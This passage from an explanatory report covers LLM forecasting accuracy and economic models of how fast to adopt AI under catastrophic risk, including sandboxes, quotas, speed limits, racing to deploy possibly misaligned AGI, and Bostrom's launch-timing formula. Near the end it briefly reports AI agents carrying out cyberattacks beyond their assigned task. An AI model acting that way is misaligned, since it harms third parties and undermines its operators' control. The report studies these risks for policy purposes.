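Vivalt also asked each model for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained the result between 75% and 83% of the time, and wider ranges went with larger errors. The exception was the oldest model, GPT-5.1, at 65%. An adviser that can identify which results it is unsure of can show the leadership where a pilot would be most informative.

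Two features of the study limit how far it applies. Most of the 14,103 initial questions were dropped because nobody could match them to a single published number. The remaining questions come from well-documented trials, which may be the easiest to forecast. Leakage of results is also hard to rule out, although Vivalt found that the models still beat the average-effect rule after she removed up to half the papers, starting with those the models had forecast best.

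Policies as governments carried them out were harder for the four models tested in *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026). Each model answered questions about 40 evaluated policies, with five prompt styles and ten repetitions, for 8,000 trials in all. The models chose correctly between an increase, a decrease and no significant change 69% of the time, ranging from 52% for GPT-4.1 to 94% for GPT-5.2. The policies were prominent enough that the models had probably read about them, so a new policy might be harder still.

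He also found that accuracy on these three-way questions fell from 72% with a plain question to 34%, about chance, when the prompt mentioned a fictitious consensus among analysts that the policy had no effect. This is a second reason to take the adviser's forecast before it sees the staff's. Asking one adviser the same question ten times is also little better than a single test. On findings that contradict intuition, taking the majority of ten answers raised accuracy only from 69% to 72%, because the models tended to repeat the same mistake.

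Event forecasting has improved the most. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported that superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, still outperformed every model on ForecastBench. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on that benchmark, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament for forecasting world events, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

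Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and was extrapolating from them, which the institute acknowledges. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems in the same season. The professionals' lead was 0.26 points a question, down from 20 in the second quarter of 2025 and far too small to distinguish from chance.

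### From many forecasts to one decision

Governments and companies already pay for such forecasts. Mantic, a British start-up, has worked for the British government, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. But leaders deciding about a successor model need separate forecasts of what will happen if they take the step and if they do not.

There is less evidence on such conditional forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 2026 blog post based on conversations at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that about a year earlier the institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The experts in those conversations expected this ability to improve gradually as models get smarter. They would not guess how the systems now compare with the average smart person, but thought they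 were still worse than top superforecasters.

Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a company's leadership about what a decision would cause. A company is more likely to let a model build its successor when early tests have gone well, so good outcomes after such decisions may partly reflect whatever made the tests go well. The leadership can't check this directly, because it will see only the outcome of the option it chooses.

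Simulated worlds avoid this problem. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game similar to Civilization. Researchers can save a game, change one thing, such as a country's form of government, then play on and score forecasts for the altered world. So far they have demonstrated this only on a small scale. Most of the benchmark asks models to forecast games without any such change, and the forecasts get worse quickly as they look further ahead. For quantities such as cities and treasury funds, the average error was 4.8 times as large 210 turns ahead as 30 turns ahead. A companion analysis found that at the longest horizons, about half of the treasury outcomes fell below the model's 10th-percentile forecast. A stage lasts weeks, while the consequences of a successor model could take years to appear, so an adviser could be well calibrated at every gate and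 still be badly overconfident about the final step.

*WhatIf-Bench* (2026), which tests forecasts of simulated systems under imposed changes, found that frontier language models scored highest overall but were less accurate on what it calls novel futures. Skill also fell as more conditions changed together. More past data improved the forecasts. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) found a similar benefit in AI research, where language models given records of earlier experiments in the same setting ranked untried changes more accurately in all five settings tested. An adviser's forecasts may therefore improve with each stage, but the final step has no earlier records of its own. The adviser must also use new results properly. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* describes earlier research in which models revised their forecasts too little, and inconsistently, when new evidence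 arrived.

All four decisions depend on AI progress, the field where forecasters have lately done worst. Astral Codex Ten writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. Some experts told its author that this may be one large correlated error, since AI capabilities tend to rise together. Others suspect that methods based on past rates do not suit the field. In either case, the errors would not average out over a company's gates.

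Suppose that at the last gate the adviser puts the chance that the new model is sound at 97%. Suppose also that the leadership can rely on this figure if the adviser is good, but that such models are sound 60% of the time if it is poor. After three successful predictions, the leadership is 77% confident that the adviser is good, so its own estimate should be 0.77 × 0.97 + 0.23 × 0.6, or about 89%. That is below the 95% at which committing was better than waiting for the truth in the earlier example. After eight successes the estimate would be just over 95%, if skill at stage predictions carries over fully to the last gate. If there is a one-in-ten chance that one easy condition explains all the successes, the estimate never rises above 90%, however many there are.

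## Models of how fast to adopt AI while learning its dangers

Governments face a wider version of the problem than the developer in the earlier examples, who was deciding about one AI model. AI spreads through an economy one industry at a time, and some industries may be unable to abandon it if it proves harmful. Since 2023, economists have built formal models of how fast AI should spread. These models share the option argument that an irreversible step should wait for useful information, but they make different assumptions about where that information comes from.

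### Learning from years without a disaster

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about AI's dangers simply because time passes. In their model, each of many sectors can use either an old technology or AI, whose productivity grows faster. There is some chance of a "disaster", meaning AI turns out to have harmful uses in many sectors. A sector using AI when the disaster strikes suffers damage in proportion to AI's productivity, and it may be unable to switch back to the old technology.

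Nobody knows whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it arrives at a constant average rate, so each year without a disaster slightly lowers the chance that one is still to come. If that chance starts at 20% and the rate is 5% a year, the chance falls to 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40.

If AI suits every sector equally well, a planner who counts all the damage should let a sector switch when

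N − O > μ × λ × η × [ O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1) × N / (ρ − g_N) ]

The left side is this year's gain from AI, the sector's output with AI (N) minus its output with the old technology (O). The right side is the expected loss from getting stuck with AI. It multiplies the current chance that a disaster is coming (μ), the yearly rate at which it would arrive (λ) and the chance that the sector cannot switch back (η) by the present value of what a stuck sector would lose. That present value depends on the discount rate (ρ), the growth rates of the old technology (g_O) and AI (g_N), and the yearly damage as a multiple of AI output (δ).

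Sectors with the least potential damage should therefore switch first. Adoption starts slowly and speeds up because the damage the planner can tolerate is roughly proportional to 1/μ. A fall in μ from 20% to 19% raises the tolerable damage by only about 5%, while a fall from 2% to 1% about doubles it.

In the 2023 working paper, Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the result by assuming damage of one to five times output, a 50% chance of being unable to switch back, a 4% discount rate and 2% growth under the old technology. If AI output grows at 2.6% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it grows at 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

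A faster-growing technology should eventually spread more slowly because the damage it can do grows along with its productivity. At 2.6% growth, permanent net damage in a stuck sector has a present value of about 71 times the first year's damage (1/0.014). At 3.8% growth, the multiple is 500. Adopting a year earlier still gains only one year of benefits, so delay loses little compared with the damage it might prevent. With the same figures, however, the faster technology should enter its first sector after about 9 years, compared with 18 for the slower one, and fall behind only after about year 22.

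In Tewari's model of a single firm, faster progress can also be a reason to delay commitment, but the danger is obsolescence. Rapid progress raises the value of AI in general but not necessarily the value of today's systems, which may soon be out of date. A firm that can upgrade cheaply therefore has little reason to wait, whereas in Acemoglu and Lensman's model upgrading increases the possible damage.

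The result depends on the damage exceeding AI's benefits in every sector after the disaster. If the damage is smaller than the benefits in some sectors, faster growth can justify faster adoption. The model also requires AI's growth rate to stay below the discount rate, because otherwise the value of the future would be infinite. It therefore cannot handle forecasts of explosive growth.

The 40- and 60-year estimates depend on inputs that nobody has measured. For example, the 20% chance of disaster was set at twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser harms. The chance of being unable to switch back matters just as much. If it were one in ten instead of one in two, full adoption would take about 22 years at the lower growth rate and 34 at the higher.

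Private firms adopt too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy and still profitable for social media companies, which would then be among the first to use it. A tax designed for each sector could correct both problems, but it requires very detailed information. A uniform tax delays adoption without changing the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider what they call a regulatory sandbox, in which sectors with low potential damage may adopt freely and the others must wait until a set date. They prove that some sandbox is always better than no regulation, as long as firms in every sector bear less than the full damage.

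### Harms that appear only in use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that years without apparent harm are equally informative whether one sector uses AI or all of them do. They say they chose this mostly for simplicity. The economist Joshua Gans drops the assumption in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025). In his model, a regulator learns about harm only if people use AI, and the chance of discovering it equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI.

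The model has two periods. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b in each period and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage d. Suppose b is 1, d is 4, and a payoff in the second period is worth 0.9 times the same payoff in the first. A regulator who could learn nothing would adopt AI if the chance of harm were below b/d, or 25%.

Now suppose that using AI reveals whether it is harmful, and that adoption is reversible. If the regulator adopts AI everywhere in the first period, it can then withdraw AI if harm appears and keep it if not. With a chance of harm μ, full adoption has an expected value of 1 − 4μ in the first period and 0.9 × (1 − μ) in the second, and the total is positive if μ is below about 39%. If μ is between 25% and 39%, the regulator should still adopt AI everywhere despite an expected loss in the first period, because finding out whether AI is harmful is worth more than that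 loss.

If adoption is irreversible, the regulator can expand it later but cannot reduce it. A larger first step is more likely to reveal harm, but it also permanently exposes more of the economy to that harm. The best first step is therefore often to adopt AI in only part of the economy. When the chance of harm is 25%, that part is exactly half.

Gans contrasts this with "lab learning", in which tests or the passage of time reveal harm without adoption. The table gives the highest chance of harm at which each option is best. It uses the same figures and assumes that tests catch half of all harms in one period. The thresholds follow from the payoffs in his January 2024 draft, where some of the printed formulas contain errors.

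| How harm comes to light | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | Adopt fully, up to 25% | Adopt fully, up to 25% |
| Through use | Adopt fully, up to 39% | Adopt fully, up to 15%; adopt partly, up to 29% |
| Through tests | Adopt fully, up to 25%; wait one period, up to 40% | Adopt fully, up to 19%; wait one period, up to 40% |

*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary for general readers from Economic Policy, the journal that published the article, describes the precautionary argument as "turned on its head" when only real-world use reveals harm. That is true if adoption is reversible. If adoption is irreversible, learning through use makes an optimistic regulator more cautious, lowering the highest chance of harm at which it adopts AI fully from 25% to 15%. Learning through use makes a pessimistic regulator bolder only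 when the chance of harm is between 25% and 29%.

Even the reversible case assumes that full adoption reveals every harm within one period. If it revealed only 30% of harms, the limit would fall from 39% to 28%. When a harm takes years to appear, such as a gradual loss of human skills, a regulator has little reason to adopt AI quickly to learn about it.

The model also assumes that information increases in proportion to scale, so a tenth of the users reveals a tenth of what everyone would. If that were true, the best choice for a reversible technology would always be full adoption or none. But if a pilot in a tenth of the economy revealed 80% of harms, it would be better than immediate full adoption when the chance of harm exceeded 29%, and it would remain worthwhile up to 54%. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) starts from this possibility. Under the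 paper's policy, a regulator first chooses between immediate release and a sandbox test, then uses the test results to decide whether the developer may release the algorithm or must withdraw it.

In a newspaper-style article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans favoured small experiments over a pause and wrote that AI's unintended consequences are likely to be hard to reverse. The recommendation is sensible, but his formal model only partly supports it. In the example, whenever any adoption is worthwhile, the best irreversible first step covers at least two-fifths of the economy, much more than a small experiment would. The case for small experiments depends on their revealing more about AI's dangers than their share of the economy would suggest.

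He also finds that when adoption is reversible, preparing to limit harm and adopting quickly to discover it are substitutes. Better defences against cyberattacks, for example, reduce what a regulator would gain by finding out early that AI makes attacks worse.

### A quota for a firm that knows more than its regulator

In both of these models the regulator knows as much as anyone. In practice, AI companies usually know more about their systems than governments do, and a government may not know how much its companies can learn. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, therefore look for the rule that gives society the best result in the worst case, across everything the firm might learn as it develops the technology. In their model, development is irreversible, and at any given level of confidence the firm wants to go further than the regulator does.

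The proposed policy combines a fixed fee with a hard quota. The firm pays the fee to take part and may then develop the technology up to the quota at no extra charge, but not beyond it.

The running example shows why both parts of the rule matter. Society gains 100 if the developer's new model is sound and loses 200 if it is faulty. Suppose the developer receives the same gain but bears only 50 of the loss. It will want to go ahead whenever it thinks the probability that the model is sound is above one-third, while society would want it to go ahead only above two-thirds. If the developer stops because its confidence has fallen below one-third, society wants it to stop too, so the regulator has no reason to interfere. When the developer's confidence is between one-third and two-thirds, it goes ahead against society's interests. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism, and the quota guards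 against it.

Without a quota, society's expected loss can grow indefinitely. Suppose that each unit of scale brings a firm a gain of 1 if the technology is beneficial and a loss of 1 if it is harmful. A harmful technology also does damage to others of 0.01 times the square of the scale. A firm that ignores this damage and is 51% confident that the technology is beneficial will scale up as far as it can. Society's expected loss is about 47 at a scale of 100 and about 4,880 at a scale of 1,000. With a tax of 0.4 per unit, the firm would scale up only if it were more than 70% confident. But a firm that is 71% confident will still scale up as far as it can, and at a scale of 1,000 society's expected loss is nearly 2,500 before counting the tax revenue.

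The worst case for society is a period without bad news that makes the firm just confident enough to continue. This pattern is natural when disasters are rare and severe, and an AI adviser with a long record of stages without problems could produce the same kind of confidence.

Koh and Sanguanmoo interpret the quota as the boundary of a regulatory sandbox. If the regulator is also learning, the quota should expand as the regulator becomes more confident that the technology is safe and shrink as it becomes less confident. The quota should respond only to the regulator's own beliefs, so a company's announcement that its AI adviser predicts no trouble should not expand the sandbox unless the regulator can check the forecast. The quota is also somewhat higher than society would want if it ignored the fee, because the regulator collects part of the firm's gain.

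### A limit on speed

The quota depends on how far development has gone and does not by itself determine how long each step should take. In *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), the firm and the regulator learn both by doing and by waiting. The two kinds of learning can interact, since some side effects appear only after enough people have used a technology for long enough.

Their rule sets a cap on the technology's scale for each period. Below the cap, the firm pays nothing and chooses freely. The cap never falls, because nobody can undo development, but the regulator can hold it in place for as long as the evidence justifies. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose, given its own information, if it ran the project.

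Suppose the regulator thinks the developer's model is 70% likely to be sound and expects to learn nothing more. Going ahead has an expected value of 10 to society, so the cap allows it. No other rule can guarantee more than 10, because the developer might know no more than the regulator, in which case no rule can beat the regulator's own best choice. A developer that knows more can only improve the result. If it would discover any fault and hold back, the expected result rises to 70. The developer slows down only when its own gains no longer justify the risk, and slowing down then benefits society even more because society bears more of the loss.

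If the regulator would learn within one period anyway whether there is a fault, it does better to keep the cap unchanged and raise it only if there is none. That plan is worth 63. If only a pilot can reveal the fault, the regulator may first raise the cap to the pilot's scale. A speed limit is thus a staged plan that someone outside the company enforces.

Under this guarantee, society can miss out on gains from a sound model. If the regulator thinks the model is only 60% likely to be sound, it does not raise the cap, even if the developer knows that the model is sound. Society then forgoes a gain of 100.

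Other rules can match the worst-case guarantee. One would keep the same cap but pay the developer 20 for reaching it. The guarantee stays at 10, but a developer that is only 25% confident would go ahead when it would otherwise have stopped. Once the project is under way, the regulator would do better to cancel the payment, and the developer would expect this. Charging for reaching the cap could instead deter a developer with little to gain, even though the step is worth 10 to society. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, only the plain cap both achieves the best guarantee and remains a rule the regulator would want to keep at every later point. The regulator can therefore adopt it without binding itself in advance.

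The proof covers one firm that is at least as willing to take risks as society is. A firm that bore all the losses and collected few of the gains might move too slowly, and a cap would not speed it up. The proof also leaves out rivals that the regulator cannot cap, the subject of racing models such as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

Waiting may also give people time to make a technology safer, and Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their results still hold if a harmful technology can become safe over time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines when a developer should pause for safety research. It finds that pausing early is better unless stronger models make the research more productive and early findings would go out of date.

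The theorems don't determine how high the cap should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo think that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal. They leave it to democratic debate to decide where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

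### Patches, pivots and silence

A regulator that adjusts a cap as evidence arrives needs a steady supply of it, much of which comes from the companies. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models a company that chooses when to change its product and how often to publish test results. The company can make a cheap, easily reversed "patch" or a costly "pivot", such as a new base model, that is harder to reverse. The best policy is to patch when a private measure of the product's quality and reputation falls to a lower threshold, pivot when it rises to an upper one, and otherwise do nothing.

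Near such a decision, one more noisy test result could abruptly shift public opinion and disrupt the timing. If publishing is cheap enough in general, the company does best to announce a short period in which it will publish nothing, and then act when it ends. Buhai suggests looking for this pattern in companies' evaluation reports and release notes, where published results should become rarer and less varied just before a major release and then jump. He has not yet tested this prediction.

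In the model, everyone knows when a quiet period begins, so silence is not a sign of bad news, but real companies don't have to announce one. If the pattern holds, a regulator will receive the least new evidence just before the steps that are hardest to undo, unless it requires companies to publish on fixed dates.

### What the disagreements come down to

| Model | Source of learning | What people can undo | Advice on speed |
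|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Time without a disaster | Some sectors can switch back, others cannot | Start slowly and accelerate; go slower if AI improves faster and its damage is large |
| Gans | Use | Everything, or nothing | Adopt quickly if reversible; often adopt partly if not |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo, quota | Development, mostly in private | Nothing | Allow free development up to a boundary that moves with the regulator's beliefs |
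| Koh and Sanguanmoo, speed limit | Development and time | Nothing | Cap the scale in each period and revise the cap as evidence arrives |
| Buhai | Published test results | Patches easily, pivots with difficulty | Patch often, pivot rarely, and stay silent before major changes |

Some people want to study AI before releasing it, and others want to release it in order to study it. They may disagree only about how harms are discovered. Researchers could narrow this disagreement by recording, for each harm found after a release, whether earlier tests had caught it and how many people were using the system when it appeared. These records would also show whether small trials reveal more harms than their size would predict, as the case for pilots requires.

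Whether rapid progress is a reason to hurry depends on how damage changes with capability. Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for slowing down applies if a model that is twice as productive does twice as much damage when it fails, but the argument is weaker if better models also make their own failures easier to contain. Incident reports that recorded both the losses and the model's capability would provide some evidence about this relationship.

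Researchers could estimate reversibility from organisations that have tried to stop using an AI system, by measuring how many succeeded, how long it took and how much of their earlier capacity they had lost. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, changing only the degree of reversibility changes the time to full adoption by two decades or more.

Whether companies' own caution is enough depends on how much of the potential harm they would bear, through liability, lost customers or insurance terms, and on whether they know more than their regulators.

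An AI adviser could help estimate all of these, and a government could score many of its estimates within a few years. The chance of a disaster is much harder to check. Suppose one adviser puts it at 20% and another at 5%, and both think that a disaster, if one is coming, has a 5% chance of arriving each year. Twenty years without a disaster would favour the second adviser's estimate by odds of only 1.1 to 1.

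## What delay costs and what it buys

The adoption models above leave out rivals who act while a government or company waits. They also assume that AI poses no risk to an industry that has not yet adopted it. In practice, a rival may be close behind, and earlier AI systems keep running during the wait.

### Four costs of waiting

One drawback of delay is that benefits arrive later. In the running example, this loss came to 7. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, written for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, Fist and Khan say that slowing AI "should not be taken lightly" because AI could bring new cures and abundant robotic labour.

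Harm that continues during a delay is a separate loss, because a late benefit does not undo it. A cure that arrives a year late still helps everyone who is ill when it arrives, but not the people who died during that year.

A company or country that waits may also lose its lead. Economists call it preemption when a rival takes the step first and the option to wait loses its value.

The remaining, less obvious drawback is that a developer holding back a new model keeps running the old one, so any fault in the old model has longer to do damage. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan calls this state hazard, the danger that builds up with each month a system is in use. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. Spreading the same advance over more months increases state hazard but doesn't change step hazard.

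In the example, waiting one period and learning the truth is worth 63, while committing now is worth 10. The table shows how large each cost of delay, taken alone and in today's terms, must be before the developer should commit now instead of waiting.

| Cost of the wait | How it enters the example | Waiting loses when |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits postponed | A late benefit keeps only part of its value | It keeps less than 14% |
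| Harm that continues | A fixed loss during the wait | The loss exceeds 53 |
| Lead lost to a rival | A rival acts first, leaving the developer with 0 | The chance exceeds 84% |
| Lead lost to a rival | A rival acts first, leaving the developer with −50 | The chance exceeds 47% |
| Risk from systems in use | The old model causes a loss of 200, which the new one would have prevented | The chance exceeds 20% |

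The last row assumes the new model would end the danger from the old one. If the new model would be just as dangerous to run, waiting does not increase this risk.

The drawbacks of waiting add up, so these limits are less generous than they look. Suppose waiting brings continuing harm of 10, a 30% chance that a rival leaves the developer with −50, and a 5% chance that the old model causes the loss of 200. Each is well inside its own limit, but together they reduce the value of waiting from 63 to about 6, so the developer should commit now.

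### When a rival may act first

Let k be the chance that a rival preempts the developer by acting during the wait. If the developer is then left with nothing, waiting is worth 63 × (1 − k). Committing today is worth 10, so waiting is better as long as k is below 84%. The limit is this high because committing today is worth so little that a developer who waits loses only 10 if a rival acts first and gains 53 otherwise.

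If the rival's success also harms the developer, by taking its customers or weakening its country's security, waiting is worth 63 × (1 − k) − 50k, and the limit falls to 47%.

Both figures assume that waiting removes all uncertainty without reducing the developer's payoff. The pilot that catches half the faults lowers the payoff by 15 whether or not the rival moves, so the highest acceptable chance of preemption falls to 31% if preemption leaves the developer with nothing and to 13% if it leaves −50. Delay is therefore a poor choice when tests are weak and rivals are strong, since the developer takes on the risk of delay and learns little.

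The chance of preemption also grows with the number of stages. If a rival has a 5% chance of getting ahead during each two-month stage, it has a 34% chance over eight stages and 51% over fourteen. In the earlier example, a good adviser needs about fourteen stages, on average, to earn 95% confidence. A leadership that waits that long may well lose the lead that allowed it to make the decision.

The likelihood of preemption depends on the size of the lead. According to Li Gan, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the American frontier stopped moving. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the gap at six or seven months. It estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese laboratories could not follow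 American ones, for example by training on their models' outputs or copying their proven methods.

ChinaTalk compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream, who loses some shelter if the leader slows. If American companies held each new model back from release for six more months, Chinese laboratories would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change. Each step in capability also takes several times more computing power than the last, so a company that gave up a large share of its chips would fall behind less than one might expect.

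The argument is weaker when the wait applies only to a company's internal use of a model, because followers can still learn from the model if the company is allowed to sell it. ChinaTalk expects limits on using AI for AI research to erase a good part of the American lead, though probably not all of it. Its estimates are for the lead between countries. One American company's lead over another may be much shorter, and a wait that binds only one of them could erase it. A law that binds all American companies would solve that problem among them, but not with foreign competitors.

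An AI adviser could help here, because forecasts such as "a rival will release a comparable model before June" can be checked within months. The adviser's record on such forecasts would be better evidence about k than its arguments.

### A catastrophe that every player shares

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (December 2025, revised May 2026), David Tan disputes option theory's suggestion that a big enough possible disaster should make everyone wait. He models two players, each deciding when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all the intellectual work people do. The first to deploy takes nearly the whole prize, but if the system turns out to be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend, both players suffer equally.

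Suppose two developers each have a model with a 0.7 chance of being sound. The first to deploy gains 100 if its model is sound, but both lose 200 if it is faulty. Going first has an expected value of 10, the same as committing now in the earlier example. Going second has an expected value of −60, because the second developer shares the loss but not the gain, so going first is better by 70.

If the disaster is ten times as bad, going first is worth −530 and going second −600, so the difference is still 70. The disaster appears in both sums and cancels out, which Tan calls the cancellation effect. In his full model, the prize changes in value over time, and each player would prefer to wait until its value reaches a threshold, as in the investment formula given earlier. Fear of the rival leads them to deploy sooner, at the point where leading and following are equally attractive, and the size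 of the disaster does not affect that point.

Tan calls the resulting trap the suicide region, the range of prizes for which a player deploys even though deployment has a negative risk-adjusted value. In the example, the region covers prizes up to about 86 when a disaster causes a loss of 200, and up to about 857 when the loss is 2,000, so a worse disaster widens it. Even a deployment that benefits the first developer can be bad for the two together. With the original figures, the first expects a gain of 10 and the second a loss of 60.

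The cancellation holds only if the rival will deploy regardless. Suppose instead that if the first developer holds back, the rival deploys with probability k, and that if neither deploys, both get nothing. With the larger disaster, going first is better only when k exceeds 88%. Below that, a rational developer would hold back because of the scale of the disaster.

This also holds only if the two models are equally risky. If the rival's model has a 10% chance of a fault and the developer's own has 30%, going first stops being worthwhile once the loss from a disaster exceeds 350. If the rival's model is riskier, the case for going first gets stronger as the disaster gets worse. A company that believes it is more careful than its competitors will reason this way, and since every company can believe this, the belief does not prevent a race.

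The assumption that the second player gets nothing does not describe AI today, when followers a few months behind have capable models and paying customers. Tan argues that AGI would be different because the first to have it could outpace everyone else in research and military power. Nobody can test that in advance. If the second developer in the example received 40 of the 100, the advantage of going first would drop from 70 to 14.

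That is the principle behind one of Tan's two remedies, agreements to share the prize. The other is to make whoever deploys a faulty system liable for twice the loss that each player suffers. Tan accepts that no court could collect after a disaster that ended civilisation. He argues that the threat would still work beforehand, because a developer cannot know whether a fault will cause a moderate disaster or a final one, and both come from the same failure of alignment. This is reasonable for a developer who fears a moderate disaster, but the threat would not deter one who expects either success or the end of civilisation.

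Helen Weeds had already shown in 2002 that competing firms may each put off an irreversible research investment when its value is volatile and success is uncertain. She compares them to marathon runners who pace one another and put off the sprint, a comparison Tan repeats. Her model differs in that starting first does not guarantee winning, so a firm that invests first risks setting off a race that it may lose.

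Tan reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon similarly concluded in 2025 that mutual restraint on AGI becomes stable once the harm from misalignment would exceed the first mover's gain. In the example, if a disaster means a loss of 300 and the other developer is holding back, deploying is worth −20, so neither wants to deploy alone. But if either expects the other to deploy, both will. Tan replies that his model describes a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. Whether restraint holds therefore depends heavily on what each side can observe of the other, so a rule that outsiders can verify is more useful than a private promise to be careful.

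Tan also predicts that "warning shots", disasters short of the worst, will not slow the race. The evidence so far is mixed. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that one of Amodei's two reasons for calling for a slowdown in September 2026 was an incident in which OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he agreed about the need for pacing. So a warning shot did change what the leaders of two rival companies said, but the first waiting period that followed lasted only 14 days.

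### How long people now alive would want to wait

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom bases his case against long delays on the people who would die during them. He counts only the interests of people who already exist. He compares developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects a superintelligence that works as intended to prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing.

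One argument starts by comparing launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence led to medicine that could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching would then raise average life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. That is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be about 33%.

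The 97% is not an argument for accepting such odds, because it leaves out the possibility of launching later, when safety research has lowered the risk. Bostrom adds this next. People go on dying at a yearly rate m₀ before the launch, and at a lower rate m₁ after a successful one. If the risk of a failed launch shrinks at a steady yearly rate r, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

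p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (r + m₀)

With his life expectancies, m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. Anyone whose risk is already below p* should launch at once. The table applies the formula to three starting risks.

| Risk falls each year by | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 14 years |
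| 25% | Launch now | Wait 3.3 years | Wait 8.1 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 4.6 years |
| 90% | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.9 years |

Bostrom's own results follow the same pattern. Very slow safety progress favours an early launch because waiting adds little safety, and very fast progress favours one because a short wait is enough. The longest waits come at intermediate rates of progress, and most are under ten years.

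Discounting future years at 3% a year lengthens the wait before launch, because centuries of extra life then count for less. The wait shortens if life after launch would be much better as well as longer, or if priority goes to the worst off.

The best length of delay is much more sensitive to whose interests count. Suppose that only humanity's survival matters, and that the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year. Under a rule that Bostrom attributes to a 2021 model by Binder, it is then best to wait until another year would reduce the launch risk by less than the background risk it adds. From a starting risk of 20% that falls by half each year, the wait becomes 7 years instead of 2.6. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the wait becomes 29 years instead of 8 months. Bostrom leaves this perspective for later work, but notes that his own 2003 paper showed that very long delays can be best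 for those who adopt it. A government that takes advice on pace should therefore ask its adviser whose interests the advice counts.

Bostrom advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which for many settings means moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. This preference for a late pause fits the exception noted earlier in Li Gan's paper. Bostrom also warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

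### Promising both a ceiling and a deadline

Regulators would like to promise both that danger will stay below some level and that the country will not fall behind. Li Gan asks whether they can keep both promises when nobody knows how productive safety research is.

In the model, a laboratory divides its computing between customers, research into stronger models and safety research. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge S, which reduces the danger of every later model. The chance of catastrophe per month is

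λ = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S)

so adding 0.69 to S halves the danger. A ceiling limits λ in every month, and a deadline limits how late any milestone may arrive.

The numbers are for a period in which AI goes from fully automating software engineering to outdoing top human experts at nearly everything, which takes 18 months at full speed. Without any protection, the last model would have a state hazard about 57 times the ceiling, so safety knowledge must halve it nearly six times. With all computing devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole reduction at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, the 18 at full speed plus the 12 that a rival would need to catch up.

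So the two promises are compatible under the model's assumptions. But if safety research is less than about three-fifths as productive as assumed, the 17.2 months becomes more than 30 and no policy can keep both promises. That limit is lenient because it leaves no computing power to build the models.

Li Gan therefore constructs a plan that does work, called learn-then-replay. The laboratory pauses development for a year and puts all its computing into safety research, then follows its original development schedule a year late. By then its computing has quadrupled, so the schedule uses an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest continues to go to safety research. The laboratory can keep both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that minimum, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% if the laboratory develops at full speed and safety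 research is as productive as assumed.

Customers receive no service until month 30, which loses them 13% of the value of five years' services. Better evidence about productivity would reduce this loss, because if the assumed figure is right, 7.5 months of safety work are enough and customers lose 4.1%.

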